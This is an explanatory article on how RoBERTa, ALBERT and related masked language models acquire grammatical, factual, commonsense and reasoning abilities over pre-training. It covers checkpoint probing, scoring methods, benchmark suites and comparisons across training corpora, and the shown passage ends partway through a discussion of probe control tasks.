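# When Language Models Learn What: Early and Late Linguistic Abilities in the Pre-training of RoBERTa and Similar Models

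## RoBERTa, pre-training checkpoints and the tests applied to them

During pre-training on raw text, a masked language model such as RoBERTa nears its final score on tests of grammar long before it does on tests of facts or commonsense, and it hardly improves on many tests of reasoning. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found this order by testing about 62 copies of a model saved during a single training run. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) found a similar order among finished models trained on different amounts of text. Models needed only 10 to 100 million words to learn most grammatical features, but billions to learn commonsense.

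### Masked language modelling and RoBERTa

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. GPT models predict each word from the words before it. A masked language model is trained to predict some of the words in a passage, which are hidden from it, using the visible words on both sides.

When "mouse" is hidden in the sentence "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen," the model receives the sentence with a blank in that position and outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "mouse" a probability of 0.25 (an invented figure). The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.39. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "mouse" would get a slightly higher probability next time. Nobody labels the text for grammar or truth, but filling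 blanks well requires some knowledge of both. For example, the blank in "The cats ____ Tim" needs a plural verb, and the correct word in "Dante was born in ____" is "Florence."

Masked models predict tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The usual masking procedure comes from BERT, a masked model that Google released in 2018. It selects 15% of the tokens for prediction, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. For a passage of 500 tokens, the model therefore makes 75 predictions, about 60 of them for tokens replaced by the mask symbol.

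RoBERTa began as a replication of BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT had received far too little training. They kept its transformer architecture, a stack of layers that each update every token's vector with information from the other tokens, and mainly changed the training. They used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trained for longer with larger batches, and dropped BERT's second training task, which was to judge whether two passages followed each other in the source. They also chose new tokens to hide each time a passage came up, a practice called dynamic masking.

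RoBERTa comes in two sizes. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, a vector of 768 numbers for each token and 125 million parameters; RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied the base size because of their limited computing budget. Both sizes are much smaller than the language models of 2026, so their scores don't measure what current models can do.

### Update steps, batches, epochs and checkpoints

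An update step is one change to the model's parameters, made after the model processes a batch of sequences of up to 512 tokens each. Working out how much text a model has processed therefore requires both the number of update steps and the batch size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training text.

Liu, Ott and colleagues compared three schedules for a model of BERT's base size: one million updates with 256 sequences per batch, 125,000 updates with about 2,000, and 31,000 updates with about 8,000. Each schedule processed roughly 256 million sequences and used the same amount of computation. Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 3.99, 3.68 and 3.77 respectively.

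For their own run, Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the schedule with the smallest batches because it let them observe training in finer detail. Their text came to 205 gigabytes, or 46 billion tokens. At 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, one update covers about 131,000 tokens, so an epoch takes 360,851 updates and the full million updates make a little under 2.8 epochs. In total, the model processed nearly 130 billion tokens, of which about 19 billion were prediction targets. Facebook trained its released RoBERTa-base on some sixteen times as many sequences as this reproduction, using 500,000 updates with batches of about 8,000.

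A checkpoint is a file holding all the parameter values at one moment of training. Researchers can load it later and test it as they would a finished model. In this run the team saved a checkpoint every 20,000 updates, with extra ones during the first 12,800. The extra checkpoints matter because the loss in a pilot run had begun to level off at 50,000 updates, a twentieth of the way through, and saving only every 20,000 updates would have put just two checkpoints before that point. Plotting a test's score over all the checkpoints gives the learning timeline for that test.

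### Three ways to test a checkpoint

A **classifier probe** tests whether a label can be predicted from the model's internal representations. For example, the researcher runs "I'm staying away from the stock" through the checkpoint, takes the model's vector for "staying", and trains a small classifier to output "verb" from that vector. The checkpoint's parameters stay frozen during this training. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used a linear classifier, the simplest kind, so that success would suggest the information is easy to extract. A larger classifier can learn part of the task by itself. In the checkpoint study, the classifier's input is a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, with weights learned along with the classifier.

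In a **behavioural test**, the researcher does no further training and uses the word-prediction layer from pre-training, either to fill a blank or to compare whole sentences. If the checkpoint's top prediction for "Barack Obama was born in ____" is "Honolulu", the researcher concludes that pre-training has stored the birthplace. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) point out in *oLMpics*, the cause may be that the item is worded differently from the training text.

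In **fine-tuning**, the researcher adds a small output layer for the task to the checkpoint and trains the whole network on labelled examples. Each checkpoint needs its own copy and training run, so Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only 14 of theirs, using the same settings for every checkpoint on a given task. The resulting score depends on both how good a starting point the checkpoint is and what the model learns from the labelled examples. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) cited the difficulty of separating the two as a reason for building *BLiMP*, a grammar test that needs no labelled training data.

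### Scoring a sentence with a masked model

Comparing sentences requires a score for each. With a left-to-right model, the score is the probability of the first word times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Multiplying a masked model's predictions does not give a sentence's probability in this way, because each prediction already uses the words on both sides.

Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, worked with a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides one token at a time, records the log probability of the hidden token given all the others, and adds up the results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, divided the sum by the number of words, to reduce the effect of sentence length:

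$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(w_k \mid S_{-k})$$

Here *n* is the number of words, *w*ₖ is the *k*-th word and *S*₋ₖ is the sentence with that word hidden. The checkpoint study uses this average.

The minimal pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" illustrates the arithmetic. The probabilities below are invented, the logarithms are natural, and each word counts as one token.

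| Hidden word | Probability, "annoy" sentence | Log | Probability, "annoys" sentence | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| cats | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Tim | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| **Average** | | **−3.11** | | **−4.61** |

The grammatical sentence has the higher (less negative) score, so the model gets this pair right. The agreement error lowers the other sentence's score in two places, because "cats" makes "annoys" unlikely when the verb is hidden, and "annoys" makes a plural noun unlikely when the noun is hidden.

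The score measures how well each word fits the others, not how probable the sentence is. Salazar and colleagues illustrate this with the name "San Francisco". GPT-2, a left-to-right model, gives "San" a log probability of −7.75, since almost any word could start a text, and the whole name totals −8.69. RoBERTa-large predicts "San" from "Francisco", so "San" gets −0.006 and the whole name totals −1.01.

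Salazar and colleagues score a sentence by the sum of its token log-probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues use the average. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) gives the average as the sum divided by the number of tokens. The two scores always rank a pair of sentences the same way when both have the same number of tokens, but they can disagree when the lengths differ. Words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens also get inflated scores. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by also hiding the tokens of the same word to the right of the one being scored.

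### The test suites

**Linguistic labels.** The probing suite by Liu, Gardner and colleagues, which the checkpoint study calls LKT, has seventeen tasks. Some concern single words, such as tagging parts of speech, as in the example above, or recognizing names. In others, the classifier receives the vectors of two words and predicts whether one depends grammatically on the other.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which applies a similar idea to marked stretches of text. For example, one item marks "Disney" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", and the correct label is "organization". The two-layer classifier receives only the vectors inside the marked stretch, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come through the frozen model. Most of the tasks concern syntax or word meaning,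 but one involves pronouns that require common sense to resolve. Zhang and colleagues apply edge probing, BLiMP and fine-tuning to the same RoBERTa models.

**BLiMP** tests grammar behaviourally, using 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. The sets cover 12 grammatical phenomena, from subject-verb agreement to limits on where a question word may come from. One pair of the latter kind contrasts "Which bikes is John fixing?" with the unacceptable "Which is John fixing bikes?" A script generates the pairs from templates written by linguists and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd, so the difference in score still reflects the grammar. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. Warstadt and colleagues checked the pairs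 with twenty native speakers. Individual judgments matched the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and majority votes 96.4%.

**LAMA** tests facts. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned entries from knowledge collections into sentences with a blank, among them "Dante was born in ____". They drew on four sources:

- Google-RE, for places and dates of birth and places of death
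- T-REx, for 41 relations from the database Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts each
- ConceptNet, for commonsense relations between everyday concepts
- SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, from which they rewrote 305 questions by hand

Petroni and colleagues define a model as "knowing" a fact if it predicts the missing word correctly. In the checkpoint study, the right answer must score higher than every other entry in RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000, so random guessing would score practically zero. The wording of the template affects the result, so Petroni and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound.

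**CAT**, the suite by Zhou and colleagues, tests commonsense by comparing the scores a model gives to sentences. One pair is "Money can be used for buying cars" and "Money can be used for buying stars." The suite also includes Winograd schemas, in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes everyday knowledge. It replaces the pronoun with each candidate noun and compares the scores of the two sentences. Other tasks offer up to four continuations of a short scene. In Zhou and colleagues' evaluation, the finished, public RoBERTa-base averaged 61.2% over the suite, compared with 41.6% for guessing and 94.5% for people.

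**oLMpics** tests reasoning with eight tasks. In one item, the model fills the blank in "A chicken ____ has horns" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Other items involve comparing ages, or the sizes of an airplane and a house. Six of the tasks have this fill-in form, with two to five candidates, and the pre-trained prediction layer can handle them without further training. The other two need a new output layer to be trained. Model size made a large difference even between fully pre-trained models. On comparing ages, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Talmor and colleagues measured 98% for RoBERTa-large and 68% for RoBERTa-base. On four of the tasks, every model they tested did poorly.

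**GLUE and SuperGLUE** are benchmarks for fine-tuning. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled nine tasks from existing datasets. Checkpoint studies often use these:

- CoLA: is a sentence grammatically acceptable?
- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- MRPC: do two sentences from the news mean the same?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?

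In an example from GLUE's diagnostic set, which tests the same kind of inference as MNLI, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second sentence does entail the first. GLUE's tasks range from 393,000 labelled training examples for MNLI to 634 for WNLI, a version of the Winograd schemas.

By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special training. In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks. In COPA, for example, the system is given the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose its cause from "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". Two of the other tasks, ReCoRD and WSC, recur in work on checkpoints. In ReCoRD, the system restores a name removed from a statement about a news article. WSC is another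 form of the Winograd schemas.

### Learning Progress-x%

To compare timelines from such different tests, Liu, Wang and colleagues reduce each one to a number. Learning Progress-x% is the number of updates a model needs to reach x% of the best score that it achieves on that test anywhere in the run. If *s*(*t*) is the score after *t* updates, then

$$\text{LP}_x = \min\{\,t : s(t) \ge \tfrac{x}{100}\cdot \max_u s(u)\,\}$$

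where *t* and *u* range over the saved checkpoints. The study gives values for x = 90, 95 and 97, calculated from the raw scores, although its plotted curves are smoothed.

As an invented example, suppose a model's best BLiMP accuracy is 80%. The 97% threshold is then 77.6%. If the checkpoint at 180,000 updates is the first to reach it, Learning Progress-97% is 180,000 updates, or 18% of a million-update run. If the same model's best score on a LAMA test is 30%, its threshold there is 29.1%. The threshold is therefore relative to the model's own best score, unlike an absolute threshold, such as 80% correct, which would be the same for every model.

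## What probes found across one RoBERTa training run

The RoBERTa-base model that Liu and colleagues trained for *Probing Across Time* reached 97% of its best score on LKT, the suite of linguistic labels, within the first 20% of its million updates. It needed 36% of the updates to reach that threshold on BLiMP's grammar pairs, and more than half of them for most tests of facts and commonsense. Its scores on several reasoning tests stayed near guessing or fell. In their slides, Liu and colleagues put facts and commonsense roughly level.

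### How the run differed from the original RoBERTa

Probing across time requires checkpoints from throughout a run, so the team pre-trained its own model, which took about 15 days on eight cores of Google's TPU chips. Besides using smaller batches, the team changed Facebook's recipe in two main ways.

Liu and colleagues had no access to CC-News, the filtered 76-gigabyte news collection that Facebook had used to train RoBERTa. They substituted 120 gigabytes from a similar collection, RealNews, and kept the other four sources: books, English Wikipedia, web pages and stories. They also replaced dynamic masking with static masking, which picks the hidden tokens only once, during data preparation. They expected these changes to lower some scores slightly without altering the pattern of learning. They reasoned that static masking would matter little because the model went through the text fewer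 than three times, which left little chance for the same masks to recur.

They shuffled the whole text before every pass. Had Wikipedia come last, facts would have looked late simply because the model met them late.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, rose over the first 10,000 updates and then declined. The closely spaced early checkpoints therefore mostly cover this warm-up. An update near the end of the run also changes the model less than one around update 50,000, which may partly explain why many curves flatten.

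### What the scores are compared with

Random guessing is the baseline for each multiple-choice test. LKT needs stricter baselines because its classifier learns from labelled examples and can pick up part of the task without RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues trained the same linear classifier on random vectors, with one fixed vector for each word. The classifier can learn from these that "the" is usually a determiner, but it learns nothing about the surrounding sentence. They also trained it on GloVe vectors, which are based on how often words occur near each other and are also the same in every sentence. A checkpoint that beats both baselines gives the classifier information that a fixed vector per word does not.

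At the other end of the scale, they ran every test on Facebook's official RoBERTa-base, to check that their own training had worked.

### Linguistic labels and grammar

The team plotted five of the LKT tasks: tagging parts of speech, recognizing names, dividing a sentence into phrases, detecting grammatical dependencies between words, and naming the type of dependency. All five curves rise early and at similar speeds, and end close to the official model's scores. The suite reaches the 97% mark at 200,000 updates, or about 26 billion tokens, which is a little over half of the first pass through the text.

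Three of the BLiMP tests reached their marks as early as LKT or earlier:

- irregular forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle", not "Aaron broken the unicycle")
- agreement between determiner and noun ("that chair", not "that chairs")
- agreement between subject and verb ("These casseroles disgust Kayla", not "disgusts")

The model took longer on some other BLiMP tests and reached the mark for the suite as a whole at about 360,000 updates, almost exactly one pass through the training data. It therefore gained nearly all of its grammar score from text it was processing for the first time.

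The agreement between LKT and BLiMP strengthens the result, because only LKT has a classifier that might have learned part of the task itself. Liu and colleagues chose the pair for this reason. They also kept the LKT classifier linear, after larger classifiers scored highly even on an untrained RoBERTa in a pilot.

The 97% mark is easier to reach on BLiMP than on LAMA, the test of facts, because guessing scores higher on BLiMP. In the earlier example, the best BLiMP accuracy was 80% and the mark was 77.6%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model has to cover only 92% of the distance from guessing to its best. On LAMA, guessing scores practically nothing, so the model has to cover the full 97%. This difference may explain some of the delay between grammar and facts. It is less likely to explain the delay between grammar and the commonsense suite, CAT, where guessing also gives a large part of the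 score.

### Facts and commonsense

Scores followed quite different curves across LAMA's four sources. Those on T-REx, the set of Wikidata relations, levelled off early. Liu and colleagues suggest this is partly why an earlier study of a related model, ALBERT, had seen little growth in factual knowledge. Scores on SQuAD and ConceptNet kept rising slowly through the run. One SQuAD item is "A Turing machine handles ____ on a strip of tape" (symbols), and one ConceptNet item is "You can use ____ to bathe your dog" (shampoo).

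The model learned very little about people's births and deaths, which the Google-RE set tests. Frequency could explain the contrast, since a person's birthplace may appear only a handful of times in 46 billion tokens, whereas many sentences connect shampoo with washing. The study did not count how often each fact occurs.

All the LAMA scores are low in absolute terms, staying below 40% on T-REx, 20% on ConceptNet, 14% on SQuAD and 6% on Google-RE. A model that has reached 97% of its best score on Google-RE still gets more than nine in ten answers wrong. The relative threshold therefore marks when improvement ends within this run, even on a test the model mostly fails.

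Results on the commonsense tests in CAT were also uneven. Accuracy rose on pairs such as buying "cars" or "stars" with money, and on SWAG, where the model has to choose how a short scene continues. It fluctuated on the Winograd schemas, which include items such as "The fish ate the worm" followed by either "The fish was hungry" or "The worm was hungry". All checkpoints scored between 46% and 64% on these schemas, where guessing gives 50%. Scores on another two-option test, about which premise supports an argument, stayed between 48% and 56%. On curves this flat, the highest point may be little more than luck, and a Learning Progress value calculated from it has little meaning.

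The official RoBERTa-base offers a partial check on the order. It was trained for far longer than the replication, so it resembles a much later checkpoint of the same model. It did barely better than the replication on LKT, but noticeably better on some tests of facts and commonsense. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in batch size and news text caused the gap. The longer training is another plausible cause, and if it is the right one, the replication was still learning facts when its training stopped. The 97% marks for facts would then fall later in a longer run, since each is relative to the replication's best score.

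### Reasoning tests

The team plotted five oLMpics tests, and almost every one shows a different pattern. The table shows them alongside the scores that Talmor and colleagues measured for the two official RoBERTa models without training them on the tasks.

| Test | Guessing | Curve during the run | Official base | Official large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy Conjunction | 33% | clearest rise | 46% | 45% |
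| Multi-Hop Composition | 33% | slight rise | 33% | 29% |
| Antonym Negation | 50% | rises, falls, rises again | 57% | 75% |
| Object Comparison | 50% | stays near guessing | 50% | 84% |
| Always-Never | 20% | highest before training, then falls | 15% | 14% |

The model scored best on **Always-Never** with random parameters, probably because some answers are much more common than others. "Sometimes" is correct far more often than "often" or "rarely", and Talmor and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 35.5%. An untrained model that happened to favour that answer would do well without any knowledge. Training would then replace this preference with one learned from text, where people seldom write that a rhinoceros never has fur. By the definition of Learning Progress, the model reaches every threshold on this test after zero updates, so the number is useful only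 together with the curve.

**Antonym Negation** tests whether the model can combine knowledge of word meanings with "not". In "He was ____ fast, he was very slow", the right word is "not". If the second half is "he was very rapid", the blank needs a word like "very". Accuracy climbed quickly, declined through the rest of the first half of training and recovered towards the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model does not store this knowledge stably. But a drift in its general preference for one of the two candidate words could produce a similar curve. The test set has only 500 items, so scores near 50% have a standard error of about two percentage points.

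Performance improves most on **Taxonomy Conjunction**, but the improvement may involve little reasoning. The task is to find a category that covers two things, such as "vehicle" for a ferry and a floatplane. In one typical error, RoBERTa-large called a crow and a horse both a type of "bird". When a wrong answer was closer to one of the two things than the right answer was, the models chose the wrong answer about 80% of the time, in effect ignoring the other thing. Talmor and colleagues also replaced key words in the template with nonsense such as "blah" and gave the models a little training on the task, and accuracy did not fall. A model could therefore improve by learning which categories go with which nouns, without considering the two nouns together.

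In **Multi-Hop Composition**, the model is given three people's ages and must identify whether the first, second or third person is the oldest. Liu and colleagues see a little learning, but all the scores in their plot lie between 30% and 37%, so even the best checkpoint barely beats guessing.

Scores on **Object Comparison** depended heavily on model size. The official base model scored 50% on comparing objects such as a nail and a fork, the same as guessing, while the large model scored 84%. Both have the same design and training objective. The flat curve in the checkpoint study therefore shows that a 125-million-parameter model failed to learn the task, though a larger RoBERTa could learn much of it from masked language modelling.

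Even a model that scores high on these tests can fail when the numbers or wording change. RoBERTa-large compared ages between 15 and 105 almost perfectly but failed outside that range. When Talmor and colleagues used birth years instead of ages, accuracy was 76%. When they put typical ages into the sentence about birth years, accuracy dropped to 12%, because the model kept giving the answer that would be right for ages. A rising curve on such a test could reflect a skill limited to familiar numbers and wordings.

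### Later models on similar tests

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran the fill-in reasoning tests on 29 models from eight families. The largest, a version of Google's T5 with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 100% on comparing ages and 90% on comparing objects. On Always-Never and Multi-Hop Composition, no model did substantially better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Lialin and colleagues concluded that existing pre-training methods could not teach these two tasks. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, most of the models reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy on Multi-Hop Composition.

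By 2025 language models could solve harder ordering problems. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) lists 100% accuracy, for answers worked out in ordinary text, on a benchmark task that requires deducing the order of three objects, and 99.2% with seven objects. The comparison with RoBERTa is loose because newer models can write out intermediate steps, while RoBERTa has to fill a single blank. Newer models also usually receive further training after pre-training, so these results don't show whether pre-training alone would have been enough.

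Newer models also do better on Winograd-style problems. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects published results on WinoGrande, a larger set built to be harder than the original schemas. Among models from 2023, Pythia with 12 billion parameters scored 66.6%, Llama 2 scored between 69.2% and 80.2% depending on its size, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. People score 94%.

Negation and comparison have improved less evenly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six models that had only been pre-trained. Their sensitivity to negation was above 95%, so the word "not" almost always affected the output. Accuracy was at least 88.7% on the positive prompts but well below that on the negated ones.

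*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compared models on ten numerical attributes of entities. The smallest models were barely above chance at deciding which of two entities had the higher value, and accuracy grew with size. Models often chose the wrong entity even though the numbers they gave when asked about each one separately implied the right answer. The flat Object Comparison curve therefore doesn't show whether RoBERTa-base lacked information about the sizes of airplanes and houses or had stored some but couldn't use it in a comparison.

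### Differences of format between the tests

The suites differ in format as well as in the knowledge they cover. LKT trains a classifier on labelled examples. BLiMP requires the model to score the right sentence above one alternative, while LAMA requires it to rank the right word above about 50,000 others. A model could rank "Honolulu" tenth for Obama's birthplace and still score zero on that item. If it only had to rank the right city above one wrong city, it might appear to learn the fact much earlier in training.

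BLiMP and CAT both compare sentences by the same averaged score, but RoBERTa still learned most CAT tests more slowly than BLiMP, so test format cannot fully explain the gap. This is the best evidence in the study that commonsense itself comes later than grammar. The evidence that facts come later is weaker, because the study has no grammar test in LAMA's fill-in format to compare it with.

Probe results also depend on wording. Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings for each reasoning task and kept the one with the highest average accuracy across the finished models they tested, so it may suit a half-trained checkpoint less well. Lialin and colleagues found that adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points in 6% of cases.

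A cleaner design follows the same facts through several task formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) does this with 105 checkpoints, 100 of them from the main stage of pre-training, and repeats the analysis on a model with 32 billion parameters. It records when each fact first emerges in each task and checks whether a fact that has emerged in one task also emerges in another. This partly accounts for the time the model takes to learn the second task itself. The RoBERTa study tests each kind of knowledge with different items, so a delay can come from the knowledge, the format or both.

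Correlations between the curves do not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two tests rank the same checkpoints, for 14 checkpoints. Tau was 0.96 for name recognition and ConceptNet, which means that the two tests ranked about 89 of the 91 pairs of checkpoints in the same order. Yet the name test levelled off early, while ConceptNet kept climbing slowly. Any two scores that keep rising will correlate highly, whether or not one ability depends on the other. A low correlation is equally hard to interpret. BLiMP's ellipsis test, for example, ended with a high score but correlated weakly with the other successful tests.

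### Training on other texts

To test whether the order depended on the training text, Liu and colleagues pre-trained five more models. Three used about 12 gigabytes each from a single source: Wikipedia, RealNews or Stories, a collection of story-like text. The fourth used 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia, and the fifth used 36 gigabytes, combining Wikipedia with equal amounts of RealNews and Stories. The token counts and numbers of passes below are estimates that assume a million updates and as many tokens per gigabyte as in the main run.

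| Training text | Size | Tokens | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, reduced | 4 GB | 0.9 billion | 140 |
| Wikipedia, RealNews or Stories | 12 GB each | 2.7 billion | 47 |
| All three combined | 36 GB | 8 billion | 16 |
| Main run | 205 GB | 46 billion | 2.8 |

In every run, the model learned linguistic knowledge before facts and commonsense, and its reasoning scores fluctuated. Learning speed and final scores varied with the training text. LKT scores varied least, probably because the LKT classifier gets the same labelled examples whatever text the model was trained on. BLiMP scores varied somewhat more.

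The training text affected the learning of facts more than the learning of other abilities. The model trained on Stories learned facts very slowly, which suggests that such text contains few of the facts in LAMA. The model trained on Wikipedia learned them faster than the one trained on RealNews, but LAMA's factual items come from Wikipedia, so this comparison favours the Wikipedia model. A model can learn a fact early only if its training text contains that fact, so the timing of factual knowledge in any run depends partly on how much the training text overlaps with the test.

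Stories also gave the worst results on most commonsense tests, although researchers have often used stories to study commonsense. On the reasoning tests, Wikipedia and RealNews produced more signs of learning than Stories did.

Increasing the Wikipedia training data from 4 to 12 gigabytes did not substantially improve results on any suite, even LAMA. This is unsurprising for grammar, since Zhang and colleagues found that most grammatical features can be learned from less than 4 gigabytes of text. The model trained on the 36-gigabyte mixture generally learned faster and finished with higher scores on every kind of knowledge. Liu and colleagues infer that diversity of text may matter more than quantity.

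That inference is plausible, but the comparison behind it is incomplete. The mixture differs from the 12-gigabyte Wikipedia run in both size and variety, and there is no run on 12 gigabytes of mixed text to separate the two effects. The small-corpus runs also weaken the team's argument about static masking. The choice of masking hardly matters with fewer than three passes over the data, but over 47 or 140 passes the model may be trained on the same blanks many times and could memorize some of the answers.

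Each corpus was used for only one run, so some of the differences between corpora may come from the random seed. This matters most for small gaps and for the reasoning curves, which were unsteady. The early rise of grammar is better supported because it appeared in all six runs, though they all used the same architecture, size and training objective.

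## Classifier probes on ALBERT, BERT and small RoBERTa checkpoints

RoBERTa learned part of speech early in its training run, as did every other language model whose checkpoints researchers have probed for it. The studies disagree about when models learn topics, semantic roles and facts. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and their training texts. The probes may also contribute, because they learn from labelled examples and can score well even when the model's representations add little.

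### Part of speech and topic in an LSTM

The earliest study compared whole networks with each other. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained an LSTM language model, a network that reads text one word at a time, to predict the next word in English Wikipedia. They also trained separate LSTM taggers on labelled text to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic category, and the Wikipedia article it came from, as a stand-in for topic. If the language model's hidden states come to resemble those of the part-of-speech tagger, it has presumably learned to represent parts of speech.

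SVCCA measures how similar two networks' hidden states are when both process the same text. It first uses singular value decomposition to remove the directions in which each network's states vary least, keeping 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted combinations of the remaining dimensions that correlate most strongly between the two networks. The score can range from 0 to 1, but two language models trained on the same text from different random starting points only reached about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez used that as the ceiling. They took the floor from taggers trained on shuffled labels.

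The language model's recurrent layers resembled the part-of-speech tagger most and the topic tagger least. Their similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to settle, falling below the floor early in training and then rising. Saphra and Lopez infer that the model at first discards the wider context that identifies a topic, because learning parts of speech improves next-word prediction more quickly.

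They also trained ordinary classifiers on the hidden states from each epoch. The results barely changed during training, although the language model kept improving, and they concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying how models learn. But they measured at the end of each epoch, which covered 227 million tokens, so they may have missed a rise that was largely over by the first measurement.

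### Words, semantic roles and facts in ALBERT

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) studied ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers all share the same parameters. This sharing keeps checkpoint files small, which helped because the team wanted to store 1,000 of them. They pre-trained the model for a million updates on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books.

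When given a full sentence, ALBERT first learned to reproduce function words such as determiners and prepositions, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. Among verb forms, the third-person singular ("runs") was easiest and the present participle ("running") hardest. ALBERT learned to predict hidden words in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately. BERT behaved similarly.

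Each curve shows accuracy as a share of its own final value, so the order reflects when each word class approached its final level. Word frequency may explain much of this order. English has only a few determiners, and they occur very often, while most proper nouns are rare.

Chiang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on ALBERT's eighth layer for four tasks. Part-of-speech tagging and phrase labelling test syntax. Coreference (finding expressions that refer to the same thing) and semantic role labelling test meaning. In "I want to find more", the semantic role of "more" is the thing to be found. Scores on all four tasks followed similar curves, so the team concluded that syntax and semantics develop at the same time. The two syntactic scores stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, and the semantic role score peaked near 150,000 and then fell slightly.

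This slip was measured only in the eighth layer, so it does not show that ALBERT as a whole lost information about semantic roles. Information that became harder to extract there may still be available in another layer. For part of speech, the layers nearest the output started out worst, overtook those nearest the input and later declined. The classifiers in the RoBERTa study use a weighted sum of all layers, which makes their scores less sensitive to shifts between layers.

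Chiang and colleagues tested ALBERT's recall of facts every 50,000 updates, using fill-in sentences for seven T-REx relations, such as "The headquarter of [X] is in [Y]". Scores stayed level on some relations but swung widely on others, and the final checkpoint was not always the best. They inferred that ALBERT retains facts from text it has processed recently and tends to lose older ones. Comparing the swings with the articles the model had just processed would test this directly.

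### The disagreement over facts

In the abstract of their ALBERT study, Chiang and colleagues state that linguistic knowledge, world knowledge and fine-tuned performance do not generally improve as pre-training proceeds. Liu and colleagues found that factual and commonsense knowledge does improve, and attribute the difference to the choice of tests. The ALBERT study used only part of T-REx, on which RoBERTa's scores also levelled off early, and left out SQuAD and ConceptNet, on which they kept rising.

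The disagreement is narrower than the abstract suggests, because Chiang and colleagues write in their introduction that ALBERT does generally gain world knowledge, while constantly renewing it. The reply by Liu and colleagues explains the missing growth but not the swings. RoBERTa could have the same swings, since an average over many relations can look steady even when individual relations rise and fall. ALBERT also trained on less than a tenth as much text as RoBERTa, and its shared parameters may affect how it stores facts. Running SQuAD and ConceptNet on the ALBERT checkpoints would separate the effect of the tests from that of the model.

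### RoBERTa trained on WikiText-103

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) probed a RoBERTa trained on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. Scores for part of speech, phrases and parse-tree structure peaked after 30 to 60 epochs, or roughly 3 to 6 billion words including repeats, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. The syntactic scores peaked 7% to 13% of the way to the best checkpoint, which came at around 450 epochs.

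This matches the early learning of grammar in the larger RoBERTa run but conflicts with the ALBERT results on semantic roles. The studies differ in architecture, training text and the layers probed, any of which could explain the conflict.

Nikoulina and colleagues accept that part of a probe's score comes from the classifier. They argue that this does not matter when comparing checkpoints, because every checkpoint has vectors of the same size and gets a classifier of the same capacity. If the classifier contributes equally each time, any difference in score must come from the vectors. They also note that Zhang and colleagues found the same trends with a probing method designed to avoid this problem.

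### Memorization and control tasks

Experiments by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* suggest that the classifier's contribution may vary. They tested how much a probe could learn by memorizing. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might always count as a preposition and "ran" as an adjective. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

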